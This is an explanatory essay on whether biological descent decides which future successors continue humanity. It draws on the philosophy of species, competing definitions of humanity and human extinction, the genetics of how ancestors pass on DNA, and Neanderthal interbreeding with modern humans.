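# Biological descent as a criterion for which successors continue humanity

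## What it means for humanity to continue by descent

Under the simplest form of the descent criterion, a future population continues humanity only if it descends biologically from humans. Philosophers who write about human extinction disagree over how much descent matters. A population descended from humans could do almost none of what humans do, and beings with no human ancestors might one day do most of it.

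Suppose that thousands of years from now the last member of *Homo sapiens* has died and six populations live on Earth. The edited people descend from humans who altered their children's genes, generation after generation, until the line could no longer interbreed with ordinary humans. The speechless people also descend from us, but they have lost language and reason. The rebuilt people have human bodies but no parents, because machines grew them from a stored record of human DNA. The emulations are computer models of particular human brains, accurate enough to behave as those people would have. The AI systems learned from human writing. The settlers came from a distant planet, where evolution happened to produce creatures genetically identical to us. All six are successors in that they have taken humanity's place, but which of them, if any, continue humanity?

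### Versions of the criterion

Descent is necessary for continuing humanity if no successor qualifies without it, and sufficient if every successor that has it qualifies. If descent is necessary, the AI systems and the settlers do not continue humanity, and the speechless people may also fail to qualify on other grounds. If it is sufficient, both the edited and the speechless people continue humanity, and the AI systems may also qualify on other grounds. Descent alone decides every case only if it is both necessary and sufficient.

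Saying that successors "descend from us" can also mean more than one thing. Genealogical descent is an unbroken chain of parents and children, while genetic descent means carrying DNA copied from an ancestor. The two usually go together, but a living person may carry no DNA from a distant ancestor, and the rebuilt people have human DNA but no human parent. A stricter meaning is membership of the species lineage, the chain of ancestral and descendant populations that biologists treat as one species over time. The edited people will have human ancestors however much they change, but if biologists would class them as a new species, they have left the lineage of *Homo sapiens*.

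Every human descends from earlier apes and, much further back, from fish, but few people would say that humans continue the fish in any meaningful sense. If descent alone does not make humans a continuation of fish, then something more than descent has to explain why humanity's descendants would continue humanity.

### The support from biology

Much of the criterion's appeal comes from an influential view in the philosophy of biology. In *A Matter of Individuality*, Hull (1978) argued that a species is a historical individual, existing at a particular place and time, and not a class of similar things. The biologist Michael Ghiselin had made the same proposal four years earlier. Copper is a class, because anything with the right structure counts as copper, wherever and whenever it exists. Hull and Ghiselin thought that a species is more like a single mammal, an individual whose parts belong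 to it because they are causally connected to one another.

The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* starts from the premise that, in evolutionary theory, species are the things that evolve. In Hull's sense, a species evolves when a trait goes from rare to common within it. Natural selection can cause this only if parents pass the trait to their offspring, and inheritance requires each generation to be in causal contact with the one before. A species that evolves by selection must therefore be a single entity that is continuous through time. An organism belongs to it as a part belongs to a whole, because of its connections rather than its features. The encyclopedia compares this to belonging to a family. A boy's best friend is not a member of his family, even if the two look exactly alike.

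Hull concluded that no trait, including reason, sociability or moral sense, makes an organism human, because an organism can be born without any of these and still be human. Being part of the human lineage is both necessary and sufficient. The settlers from the distant planet fail this test despite their genes. *What is an individual*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, describes almost the same case, in which humanoids on a planet called Arcturus V match humans biologically but are not *Homo sapiens*. An atom of gold, by contrast, is gold even if it comes from Andromeda.

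Another reason to define a species by descent is that defining it by shared traits has failed. Biologists have had great trouble finding a trait that every member of a species has and no other organism has. Mutation and random drift can remove a trait from some later members. Related species share genes from common ancestors, and unrelated species can evolve the same trait independently, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs.

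It is less clear how widely biologists accept the thesis. *The individuality of species* (Quarfood 1999) reviewed Hull's arguments and the philosopher Philip Kitcher's counterarguments, and concluded that we can think of species as individuals but need not. In a 2017 survey of 193 biologists in the United States and the European Union, under 3 percent took the individualist position. But a biologist can reject the claim that a species is an individual and still sort organisms by ancestry, and according to the encyclopedia, the standard view among taxonomists is that species are continuous genealogical lineages.

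### Devitt's objection

Devitt, who reports that survey, is also a persistent critic of defining species by history alone. In *Historical biological essentialism*, he argues that history is only part of what makes an organism a member of its species. His example is the Indian rhino, which has one horn. Something inside each embryo, probably mostly genetic, makes it grow into a one-horned animal, while the rhinos' ancestry explains how one-horned rhinos came to exist. Devitt argues that being an Indian rhino helps explain the horn in both ways, so the nature of the species must have an intrinsic part as well as a historical one.

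Devitt then considers two ways to define a species by descent alone and finds that neither works. The first defines tigers as whatever descends from the particular animals that founded the species, including one named Benji. If Benji had never lived, the other founders might have given rise to a species indistinguishable from tigers, yet by this definition there would have been no tigers. The second definition names a kind of ancestor instead of particular animals. But if a species is defined only by descent, the ancestral kind is also defined only by its descent from a still earlier kind. When species A splits into B and C, both are "descended from A", so the description does not distinguish zebras from horses. Nor does such a chain of ancestors help explain why tigers have stripes. Devitt therefore includes intrinsic properties at every stage, so that an organism belongs to the species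 if it has a certain inner constitution as the result of a history in which organisms of one constitution evolved into organisms of another.

Applied to humans, the objection is that we can't identify who descends from humans until we have said who the humans were, and that defining those humans by their ancestors raises the same question about the ancestors.

Defenders of the historical view reply that biologists explain a zebra's stripes by a mechanism in the embryo but don't treat that mechanism as a condition of being a zebra. Some zebras lack it, and cats have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of ring species, whose populations form a geographic ring in which neighbours can mate but distant populations cannot. Reproductive mechanisms vary around the ring, and the animals are one species because they belong to the same lineage. Devitt (2023) still defends the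 partly intrinsic view in a chapter of a later book.

Hull and Devitt disagree most about whether descent is sufficient. Hull holds that the right lineage is enough to make an organism human, which Devitt denies. They are closer on whether descent is necessary, but Devitt requires the right kind of history rather than shared ancestry. If another planet's whole tree of life matched ours, organisms there would have that kind of history without sharing a single ancestor with life on Earth. Devitt says there is no fact about whether duplicate tigers on such a planet are really tigers, because our ways of classifying animals were never meant for such a case. He would presumably say the same about whether the settlers are human.

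Even philosophers who define species historically do not think that descent alone keeps organisms in the same species indefinitely. Samir Okasha, whom Devitt quotes, places us in a segment of the family tree that began in Africa some 300,000 years ago and has produced no daughter species since. Members of a daughter species would descend from us but would not be *Homo sapiens*. Hull's comparison of a species to a single organism has the same implication. An organism's children are not that organism, though in an ordinary sense they carry on its family after it dies. Biology can establish that the edited people belong to a different species, but that leaves open whether they continue humanity, because the philosophers of biology were asking only what makes an organism a member of a species.

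### Rival definitions of humanity

Philosophers who write about extinction have mostly defined humanity without reference to the human species. Nick Bostrom defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* quotes him as seeing no reason to think that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. In his view, if our species changed so much that it could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, the change need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), speaks of humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word "humanity" to include them.

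Both definitions include a condition about origins, but neither mentions biological descent. Ord's new agents must come from us in some way, which could include being built by us. Bostrom's condition is looser, requiring only that intelligent life originate on Earth. If humans died out and crows later evolved high intelligence, the crows would meet this condition. Taken literally, the definition would then imply that humanity had continued through animals that did not come from us.

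Finneron-Burns rejects both. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so she holds that humanity would have ended if uploaded minds or AI systems replaced us, even if the machines could do everything humans can. She regards that outcome as no better than extinction. To explain why bodies matter, she draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may not matter from the cosmic point of view which species makes scientific discoveries, but we feel a kinship with our own kind.

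The wording of her definition suggests that it requires only a certain type of body, and on that reading both the rebuilt people and the settlers qualify. Her reasoning, however, suggests that it requires descent. By "humans" she means members of *Homo sapiens*, and she excludes aliens and AI systems because they are not of our species. If Hull is right about species, membership in a species depends on ancestry, so the word "human" makes descent part of the definition. If Devitt is right, membership depends partly on ancestry and partly on inner constitution. Kinship, too, ordinarily means a family tie, although we may also feel something like it for a stranger who merely resembles us.

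The edited people raise a similar difficulty. Finneron-Burns remarks in a note that *Homo sapiens* might disappear by evolving into another species of *Homo*, and presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not call this the extinction of humanity. She takes this as a sign that people do not really care about preserving the species itself. Read strictly, her own definition implies that humanity would end at that point, despite an unbroken line of parents and children. She could avoid this result by counting any species of *Homo* as human, a usage she mentions and sets aside. She does not say which she would choose, so it is unclear whether the edited people would count as human under her definition.

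### Whether descent is enough

The speechless people are an extreme version of a case Finneron-Burns calls the Stupid Virus. A virus spreads across the Earth and takes away everyone's ability to reason. People go on living, and presumably having children, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. They are still *Homo sapiens*, and they still descend from earlier humans in every sense of the word. If we think humanity has not survived the virus, descent is not sufficient for its survival.

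Someone who thinks descent is enough for humanity to continue can reply that humanity survives the virus but loses what made it valuable. Finneron-Burns notes a related ambiguity in the philosopher Johann Frick's argument that we have reason to preserve humanity in a flourishing state. Frick might mean that flourishing is part of what humanity is, or that it gives humanity its worth. A defender of descent can add that we still count people as human when illness or injury takes away their reason, and that the infected line might recover its abilities in time, which a population with no human ancestry could not do.

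The comparison with individuals is weaker than it looks, because a person who has lost the power of reason still lives among people who can reason and who include that person in their language and customs. After the virus, nobody is left to do this. The possibility of recovery is a better argument, but it shows only that descent may preserve a chance of humanity's return. If the speechless people's loss is permanent, they have no such chance, and saying that humanity continues through them seems to mean only that human organisms continue.

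Finneron-Burns's other cases are weaker objections to the claim that descent is sufficient for humanity to continue. In Hell on Earth, every person lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government, and she concludes that humanity has ended there as well. Most people would more naturally say that humanity was suffering. Her conclusion comes from including flourishing in the definition of humanity, and it is a reason to be wary of doing so. A case of Frick's is a stronger objection. He imagines a series of discrete generations of humans, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that an earlier one existed. The species survives, he writes, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Everyone in this case can still reason, so what is missing must be a connection between generations that ancestry alone does not provide.

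The six populations show how far the definitions diverge. The descent column is based on the genealogical reading, with descent as both necessary and sufficient for continuing humanity.

| Population | Descent | Bostrom | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited people | Continues | Continues, if intelligent | Continues, if moral agents | Depends on whether their bodies count as human |
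| Speechless people | Continues | Does not | Does not, if his reason for speaking of humans decides | Does not |
| Rebuilt people | Does not | Continues | Continues | Continues only if a type of body is enough |
| Emulations | Does not | Continues | Continues, if moral agents | Does not |
| AI systems | Does not | Continues, if intelligent | Continues, if moral agents | Does not |
| Settlers | Does not | Does not | Does not, since we did not give rise to them | Continues only if a type of body is enough |

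### What "human extinction" means

People who define humanity differently can mean different events by "human extinction" without noticing. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) makes this point about a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which prominent AI scientists and company heads called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". In Torres's terms, terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens when our species dies out and leaves no successor. Normative extinction happens when we have successors but they lack something successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

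Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. If a badly designed AI killed everyone and then made paperclips forever, our species would have undergone terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would still exist. It would also be normative extinction, because most of us would place little value on a universe of paperclips. If genetically engineered posthumans peacefully replaced us, that would also be terminal extinction, but many transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond present human nature, would call it progress. Two people could therefore agree on a statement about extinction even if one hopes for the future that the other fears.

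Torres goes further and claims that a whole bloc of technologists and philosophers cares little whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The essay is a polemic, and its evidence for that claim is selected quotations, some from writers with unusually strong views. The point about definitions holds even if that claim is wrong.

A believer in the descent criterion fits awkwardly into this scheme. Such a person fears the death of the last human descendant, whatever its species. Terminal extinction can happen before that, since the edited people may outlive *Homo sapiens*, and final extinction can happen after it, since AI systems may outlive them both. The closest match is normative extinction, with descent as what successors ought to have. But Torres's examples of what successors might lack are consciousness and moral status, which belong to the successors themselves, whereas descent is a relation to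 someone else. The believer still has to explain why lacking that relation should matter as much as lacking consciousness.

### Three separate questions

Disputes about successors often run together what we are called, what continues us, and what we have reason to care about.

Whether someone is called human is a matter of classification, and the word already has several uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, it can mean *Homo sapiens*, include older species of *Homo*, or apply only to people with the symbols and complex tools of behavioural modernity, which may not have been fully in place until about 50,000 years ago. The edited people might be human in one of these senses and not in another, and giving them a new Latin name would not change their ancestry or their lives.

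The descent criterion offers an answer to whether our successors continue humanity, which depends on how they are related to us. Whether we have reason to care about them, or to prefer them to some other successor, is a question about value. Many arguments move from one question to another without justifying the step. "They are not *Homo sapiens*, so humanity has ended, so something terrible has happened" makes two inferences, and each needs its own premise. Someone might also argue in the opposite direction that AI successors are conscious and flourishing, so we should be glad of them, and therefore humanity lives on. But a person could be glad of them and still think that humanity ended with the last human child.

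## Ancestors who leave descendants but no DNA

In ordinary families, a person can have descendants within a few centuries who carry none of their DNA. None of us would exist without every one of our ancestors from ten generations back, but we have more likely than not inherited no DNA from any given one of them. Someone who wants their line to continue could therefore want descendants or surviving DNA, and the chances of achieving each are very different.

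### Inheritance in blocks

Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, the long DNA molecules that carry our genes. Geneticists call 22 of these pairs autosomes, and the remaining pair determines sex. One chromosome in each pair comes from the mother and the other from the father. When a parent makes an egg or sperm cell, the two chromosomes in a pair line up, break at a few matching places and exchange segments, a process called recombination. The egg or sperm then receives one reassembled chromosome from each pair. A child therefore gets half of each parent's DNA, and that half is a mix of segments from the two grandparents on that side.

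On average, only about 33 exchanges occur across the 22 autosomes in each generation, so DNA passes down in large blocks. A woman receives 22 autosomes from her mother. These divide into about 55 blocks when traced back to her mother's parents, with each block coming from one grandparent. One generation further back, they divide into about 88 blocks from four great-grandparents. Each further generation adds about 33 blocks but doubles the number of ancestors, so the ancestors soon outnumber the blocks.

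The population geneticist Graham Coop estimates how much DNA distant ancestors contribute in *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013), a post on his blog gcbias. Nine generations back, a person has 256 ancestors on their mother's side, and the DNA inherited through the mother comes from them in about 286 blocks. That averages little more than one block each, and chance decides who supplied which block, so some of the 256 supplied several and others none. Because DNA is inherited in blocks rather than blended, an ancestor's contribution can disappear when their last surviving block is not passed to the next child.

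### The chance of inheriting nothing

Coop turned this reasoning into a formula in a later post, *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013). At k generations back, the autosomes from one parent are in about 22 + 33(k − 1) blocks, and there are 2^(k − 1) ancestors on that parent's side. Dividing the blocks by the ancestors gives the average number of blocks per ancestor. Coop assumes that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Under that distribution, the chance of getting zero is e raised to the power of minus the average. The chance that a given ancestor k generations back contributed no autosomal DNA is therefore approximately

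exp(−(22 + 33(k − 1)) / 2^(k − 1)).

Seven generations back (k = 7), a person has 64 ancestors on one parent's side, and the DNA inherited through that parent is divided into 220 blocks. That averages 3.44 blocks per ancestor, so the chance of inheriting no DNA from a particular one is exp(−3.44), or about 0.03. This chance passes one half at ten generations.

| Generations back (k) | Ancestors, both sides | Average blocks per ancestor | Chance of no DNA from a given ancestor | Expected number who contributed DNA |
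|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 3.44 | 3.2% | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.62 | 53.6% | 475 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.19 | 82.9% | 702 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 0.06 | 94.6% | 878 |

The formula matches Coop's simulations, which use real recombination data. It also fits the figures he gave a reader for twelve generations back: about an 82 percent chance that a given ancestor left no DNA, and around 700 genetic ancestors in total. Nautilus repeats a lower estimate by the geneticist Luke Jostins, who put the chance of a genetic link to an ancestor ten generations back at 12 percent, where Coop's formula gives 46 percent. Coop thinks Jostins's code had errors, and Jostins has added a note to his old post directing readers to Coop's.

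The formula covers only the autosomes. Mothers also pass on a small separate set of genes, the mitochondrial DNA, and fathers pass a Y chromosome to their sons. In a family tree in Coop's *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017), the first man on the all-male line to contribute no autosomal DNA lived seven generations back, but he would still have passed down his Y chromosome. These exceptions matter little overall, because at ten generations they concern only two of the 1,024 lines, one all-female and one all-male.

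A more serious simplification is that the formula treats all the ancestors in a generation as different people. *Our vast, shared family tree* (Coop, 2017) describes a simulated population of 100,000 in which a person's ancestors began to repeat nine generations back. Fifteen generations back, the person had fewer than 25,000 distinct ancestors, compared with nearly 33,000 if none had repeated. An ancestor who appears in a tree many times has more chances to pass on a block of DNA. *GENLIB*, a paper about software for analysing family records, reports an extreme case from Quebec, where one person descends from four founders by 176 routes. Those four also made the largest genetic contribution of any founders in the records, although other founders had more descendants. Ancestors with the most descendants tend to be more distant, which reduces their genetic contribution.

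### Ancestors of everyone alive

The doubling of ancestors with each generation back, which thins out any one ancestor's DNA, also spreads that ancestor's descendants through the population. A family tree has more than a billion places to fill thirty generations back, so the same people must fill many of them, and different people's trees overlap. In 1999 the statistician Joseph Chang proved that in a population of constant size N whose members mate at random, everyone's most recent common ancestor lived about log2(N) generations ago. For a million people, that is about 20 generations, or 500 years, according to Olson in *Research on Ancestry*. Everyone alive about 1.77 × log2(N) generations ago, or 35 generations for the same million, is an ancestor of either the whole present population or nobody in it. Roughly 80 percent of them are ancestors of everyone, and the other 20 percent have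 no living descendants.

*Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) used two models with geographic barriers, because people do not choose mates at random from the whole world. *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (Freethought Blogs, 2006) describes the assumptions of both. The simpler model had ten regions, with random mating within each and one pair of migrants per generation between neighbouring regions. It had a fixed population of 250 million, about the number of people alive in AD 1, and generations of 30 years. The other model simulated continents, countries and towns. People had one chance to leave their birth town, rarely reached distant countries, and could change continents only through certain ports. Generations overlapped, and birth rates on each continent followed historical estimates.

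| Model | Most recent common ancestor | Everyone an ancestor of all or none |
|---|---|---|
| Random mating worldwide | about AD 1100 | about AD 400 |
| Ten regions | 300 BC | about 3000 BC |
| Continents, countries and towns | AD 55 | about 2000 BC |
| Very conservative settings | 1415 BC | 5353 BC |

Barriers delay the common ancestor by so little because a few links between groups are enough. Olson explained in an email, which Carl Zimmer printed in *More on Common Ancestors* (2004), that someone from one village only needs to have children occasionally with someone from the next. Once a newcomer's descendants are established, their number grows exponentially in the new place too.

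The dates depend on migration rates, which Rohde and his co-authors admitted were very poorly known. In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks cites later genetic research showing that South Asian ancestry reached Aboriginal Australians within the last several thousand years and that many Polynesians have South American ancestry. He concludes that the migration rates in the 2004 models were probably too low, which would make the true common ancestor more recent. Coop adds that even quite high levels of inbreeding make little difference to such results.

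The hardest case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia some 12,000 years ago. Hawks knows of no evidence that anyone crossed the strait again until European ships arrived in the 1600s. If nobody did, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive in 1800 must have lived before the flooding. British colonisation then killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians through disease and murder, and within about a century all their remaining descendants also had British or other ancestors. The recent date for the common ancestor of everyone alive today is therefore partly a result of who survived.

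No DNA test can confirm the common ancestor directly. Hawks thinks it very likely that most living people inherited no DNA from that person. The genetic evidence supports the models' assumptions about migration, and it follows from those assumptions by arithmetic that this ancestor existed.

### Ancestors of everyone who left DNA to no one

A person can be an ancestor of everyone in a population without having passed on DNA to any of them. Gravel and Steel (2014), in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, call such people "super-ghosts" and prove that a large, randomly mating population almost certainly has some, not much further back than its most recent common ancestor. Suppose a woman has one child, who has one child, and so on for a dozen generations. Her DNA can pass down only through that line, and by the end there may be none left. If the last person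 in the line then has several children, their descendants may spread until everyone in the population is descended from the woman, though no one carries any of her DNA.

Super-ghosts are rare. In Gravel and Steel's simulations of large populations, about 0.5 percent of people had become super-ghosts after 100 generations and 1.4 percent after 1,000. About 80 percent of people become ancestors of everyone, so nearly all of these universal ancestors still had DNA in at least one descendant. An ancestor's DNA thus vanishes from most individual descendants long before it vanishes from the population. It may eventually vanish from the population too, because given unlimited time, each position in the genome comes to trace back to a single person, but this happens extremely slowly. Gravel and Steel warn against applying their percentages to real populations, because even a brief early rise or fall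 in population size can change them a great deal.

### Whose line continues?

A woman alive today may hope that her line will last as long as humanity does. If she means her family tree, she will eventually be an ancestor of everyone or of no one. Hawks estimates that if the population stays at eight billion for another 33 generations, about a thousand years, at least one person now living will have become an ancestor of the entire species. Chang's formula implies that everyone now living would be an ancestor of all or none after about 58 generations of random mating, though real populations would take longer. If her line survives, her descendants that far ahead will also be the descendants of everyone else whose line survived, so she can't coherently want her own line to continue instead of theirs.

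A person alive today has reason to expect that a little of their DNA will last somewhere, but that almost none of their descendants will carry it. Coop estimates that a person born 33 generations from now will carry about 2,150 blocks of autosomal DNA from our generation. Those blocks can have come from at most about 2,150 of the billions of people alive today.

Anyone who uses descent to decide what continues humanity faces the same choice. If continuing an ancestor requires carrying that ancestor's DNA, hardly anyone alive continues any given person of the Middle Ages, even among people who can document their descent. If a chain of parents and children is enough, all of us continue everyone who lived about 5,000 years ago and has living descendants, and one marriage in a remote generation establishes descent as fully as a thousand would.

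### The gene pool

A defender of genetic descent can reply that the criterion requires the continuation of humanity's gene pool, meaning all the genetic variation in the population, rather than any one person's DNA. Even if many of a person's ancestors left them no DNA, others must have supplied the whole genome, since the DNA had to come from someone in every generation. *What is ancestry?* explains that a person has two copies of the DNA at each position in the genome, and each copy has a single path back through the family tree. Different positions follow different paths, but all of the paths lie inside the tree. A future population whose ancestors were all human would therefore have a wholly human gene pool, apart from new mutations, even if most people alive today had contributed nothing to it.

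This answers the worry that genetic descent from humans must fade with time, but it also removes any personal stake in the descent criterion. The gene pool continues just as well if a childless woman's neighbours have the children, so her wish for her own DNA to survive is no reason to accept the criterion. The number of people who contribute also matters little. If a catastrophe left a few thousand survivors and their descendants refilled the Earth, the new population would draw its whole gene pool from humans, even though nearly everyone alive before the catastrophe would have left nothing to it. Most of us would say that humanity had survived. If so, we care that there is a human population, regardless of whose DNA it carries.

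The reply also makes descent a matter of degree. A person either has a given ancestor or does not, but a population can draw 98 percent of its gene pool from one earlier population and 2 percent from another. Anyone who relies on the gene pool has to say how large a share an earlier population must contribute to count as having continued.

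## Neanderthals: a vanished population with living descendants

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. In their last few thousand years, some of them had children with modern humans who had come from Africa, and billions of people now carry a little of their DNA. Neanderthals therefore have living descendants in both the genealogical and the genetic sense, although nobody alive is a Neanderthal.

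### How geneticists detect the mixing

In 2010, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology combined DNA from three individuals found at Vindija, Croatia, into a rough draft of the full Neanderthal genome. Neanderthals and modern humans had common ancestors more than half a million years ago, and their genomes are alike at almost every position, so the researchers could not measure Neanderthal ancestry in living people by counting how much DNA matched. A person who is 2 percent Neanderthal inherited 2 percent of their genome from Neanderthals who interbred with modern humans.

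The researchers' solution, which the review *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* explains, was to look for lopsided matches. Take four genomes in this order: an African person's, a non-African person's, a Neanderthal's and a chimpanzee's. Call the chimpanzee's version of a DNA letter A, since it is probably the older one, and call a newer version B. The useful positions are those where the Neanderthal and only one of the two people have B. If that person is the non-African, the pattern is ABBA, and if it is the African, the pattern is BABA. Without interbreeding, chance should produce the two patterns about equally often, and the following statistic should be close to zero:

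D = (ABBA − BABA) / (ABBA + BABA)

Non-Africans matched the Neanderthal too often for that, and the researchers estimated their Neanderthal ancestry at 1 to 4 percent.

The extra variants that Neanderthals share with non-Africans could also have come from a division within the ancient African population. If Neanderthals and the ancestors of non-Africans both came from the same group, they would share these variants even if they never met again. Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, estimated from patterns in European genomes that DNA last passed from Neanderthals to the ancestors of Europeans between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago. A division that existed before Neanderthals did would have produced a much older date.

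### Neanderthal DNA in living people

Neanderthal DNA makes up 1 to 2 percent of the genome in most people whose ancestry lies outside sub-Saharan Africa, and East Asians have about 20 percent more of it than Europeans and West Asians, according to Popular Archaeology's *A new timeline for Neanderthal interbreeding with modern humans*. Live Science's *Humans and Neanderthals interbred* reports that some African groups have up to 1.5 percent, inherited from people who interbred with Neanderthals in Eurasia and later moved to Africa.

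Geneticists disagree about why East Asians have more Neanderthal DNA than Europeans. *Different historical generation intervals in human populations* explains that Europeans may have started with the same share and then mixed with a population that had no Neanderthal ancestry, which would have diluted it. Alternatively, the ancestors of East Asians may have interbred with Neanderthals again. *Refining models of archaic admixture in Eurasia with ArchaicSeeker 2.0* proposed a second wave of interbreeding that supplied up to about 1 percent of the East Asian gene pool, but dated it to between 37,500 and 33,000 years ago, after Neanderthals had apparently disappeared. A larger study in 2024 found no sign of a second wave in East Asians.

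Different people carry different segments, so living people together preserve more of the Neanderthal genome than any one of them does. Two people with 2 percent each hold 4 percent between them if none of their segments overlap. Each additional person tends to add less, because many people inherited the same segments, and in some regions of the genome nobody has any Neanderthal DNA. The estimated total also depends on the method used to find the segments. *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* compared maps made by different methods and found large differences outside a shared core.

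### Dating the main period of mixing

Recombination breaks up inherited blocks of DNA over generations, so long Neanderthal segments indicate more recent mixing than short ones. Geneticists measure segments in centimorgans. A stretch one centimorgan long has about a 1 percent chance of being broken in each generation, so after t generations the average surviving segment is about 100/t centimorgans long. The average is 1.25 centimorgans after 80 generations, but only about 0.06 after the 1,600 or so generations that separate us from the Neanderthals. Ancient skeletons are valuable because their Neanderthal segments had less time to break up.

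Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, analysed six people from a cave at Ranis in Germany and one from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, who all lived about 45,000 years ago. The two best-preserved genomes were 2.9 percent Neanderthal. From the lengths of the Neanderthal segments, the team estimated that interbreeding had occurred 56 to 98 generations earlier, most likely about 80. Using 29 years per generation and a radiocarbon date for one of the skeletons, they dated the interbreeding to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. The edges of the segments also matched those in living people more often than expected by chance. Separate episodes would have left edges in different places, so the Ranis people and all living non-Africans probably got most of their Neanderthal DNA from the same episode.

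In the larger study (*Neanderthal ancestry through time*, 2024), Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues compared Neanderthal DNA segments in 59 ancient and 275 present-day people. They concluded that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA came from one long period of contact between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. The two studies agree, which makes the date fairly secure. The length of the period is harder to estimate from genomes, a problem that *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* examines.

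Some early Europeans, from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria and Oase in Romania, had Neanderthal ancestors within roughly the previous 20 generations. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* (Hajdinjak, Mafessoni and colleagues, 2021) reports 3.0 to 3.8 percent Neanderthal ancestry in the people from Bacho Kiro and 6.4 percent in a man from Oase. Their groups contributed little or nothing to later populations.

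### Human DNA in Neanderthals

Much earlier, DNA also passed from modern humans to Neanderthals. Li, Comi and colleagues, in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, looked for traces of it. Modern humans were more genetically varied than Neanderthals, so a segment of human DNA in a Neanderthal should make the two copies of that part of its genome differ more than usual. The team searched the genomes of 2,000 living people for apparent Neanderthal segments. In Africans, but not in other people, those segments fell disproportionately in the parts of the Neanderthal genome where the two copies differed more than usual. The most likely reason is that many of the matches were human DNA that Neanderthals had acquired, so some of the apparent Neanderthal ancestry in Africans actually comes from modern humans.

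Li and colleagues estimated that human DNA made up 2.5 percent of the genome of a Neanderthal from Vindija and 3.7 percent of one from the Altai Mountains in Siberia. Smithsonian Magazine's *Early Humans Migrated Out of Africa Several Times, DNA Study Suggests* dates the arrival of this DNA to two periods, 200,000 to 250,000 and 100,000 to 120,000 years ago. The diversity it added had led earlier researchers to overestimate the number of Neanderthals, and correcting for it lowers the estimate by about 20 percent.

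### What selection removed and kept

Neanderthal DNA is unevenly distributed across living people's genomes. Five large regions, called Neanderthal deserts, have almost none. The usual explanation is that Neanderthal variants there harmed the health or fertility of people who carried them, so natural selection removed them. None of the Ranis genomes has a Neanderthal segment in a desert, although the Zlatý kůň genome has one, so most of the deserts had formed within about 80 generations of the mixing. Iasi and colleagues also found that most selection, both for and against Neanderthal variants, took place within about 100 generations of the mixing.

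The variants that became common mostly affect immunity, skin pigmentation and metabolism. Neanderthals had adapted to Eurasia's climate and diseases over a long time, and some of their children with newcomers inherited those adaptations. Other variants became useful only later, including one that protects against COVID-19.

In *Tracing the signature of African-to-Neandertal gene flow*, Hawks describes evidence that some of the human DNA that entered Neanderthals also harmed them. The deserts may therefore reflect a mismatch between two long-separated populations more than any general inferiority of Neanderthal genes.

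Alexander Platt and his colleagues proposed a different explanation for the deserts on the X chromosome in *Science* in February 2026. They compared Neanderthal genomes with those of 73 African women from populations without Neanderthal ancestry, and found significantly more human DNA on the Neanderthals' X chromosomes than on their other chromosomes. If the two populations' X chromosomes had been incompatible, human DNA should have been scarce there. Platt's team argues instead that most couples consisted of a Neanderthal man and a modern human woman. Since a man has one X chromosome and a woman has two, few Neanderthal X chromosomes would have entered the human population, while many human ones would have entered the Neanderthal population. Platt told Live Science that he had no idea whose preference this was. Selection remains the main explanation for the deserts on other chromosomes.

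### Replacement or absorption

Geneticists agree that some Neanderthals joined modern human groups, but disagree about what happened to the rest. Svante Pääbo, who led the work on the first Neanderthal genome, called his view "leaky replacement" in a talk that *Understanding human evolutionary history* summarises. He meant that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals after a modest amount of DNA had passed between the two groups.

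Li and colleagues put more weight on absorption. They think their smaller estimate of Neanderthal numbers and the history of repeated mixing fit a shrinking population that was eventually absorbed into the modern human gene pool. Joshua Akey, a co-author, compares modern humans to waves that slowly eroded a beach. In Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*, he says that modern humans outnumbered the Neanderthals and "incorporated them into modern human populations".

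New evidence from late Neanderthals complicates that picture. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports on DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France within about the last 52,500 years. Modern humans were in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, but none of these Neanderthals showed signs of recent ancestry from them. Harmful mutations also had not built up in Neanderthals over time, which is evidence against the theory that genetic decline drove them to extinction.

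These results make it harder to suppose that every Neanderthal community merged gradually with its human neighbours, but they don't refute absorption. Children of mixed couples who grew up among modern humans would have left Neanderthal DNA in human skeletons, as at Bacho Kiro and Oase, and no human DNA in Neanderthal ones. In Belgium, radiocarbon dates suggest the two populations may never have lived in the area at the same time.

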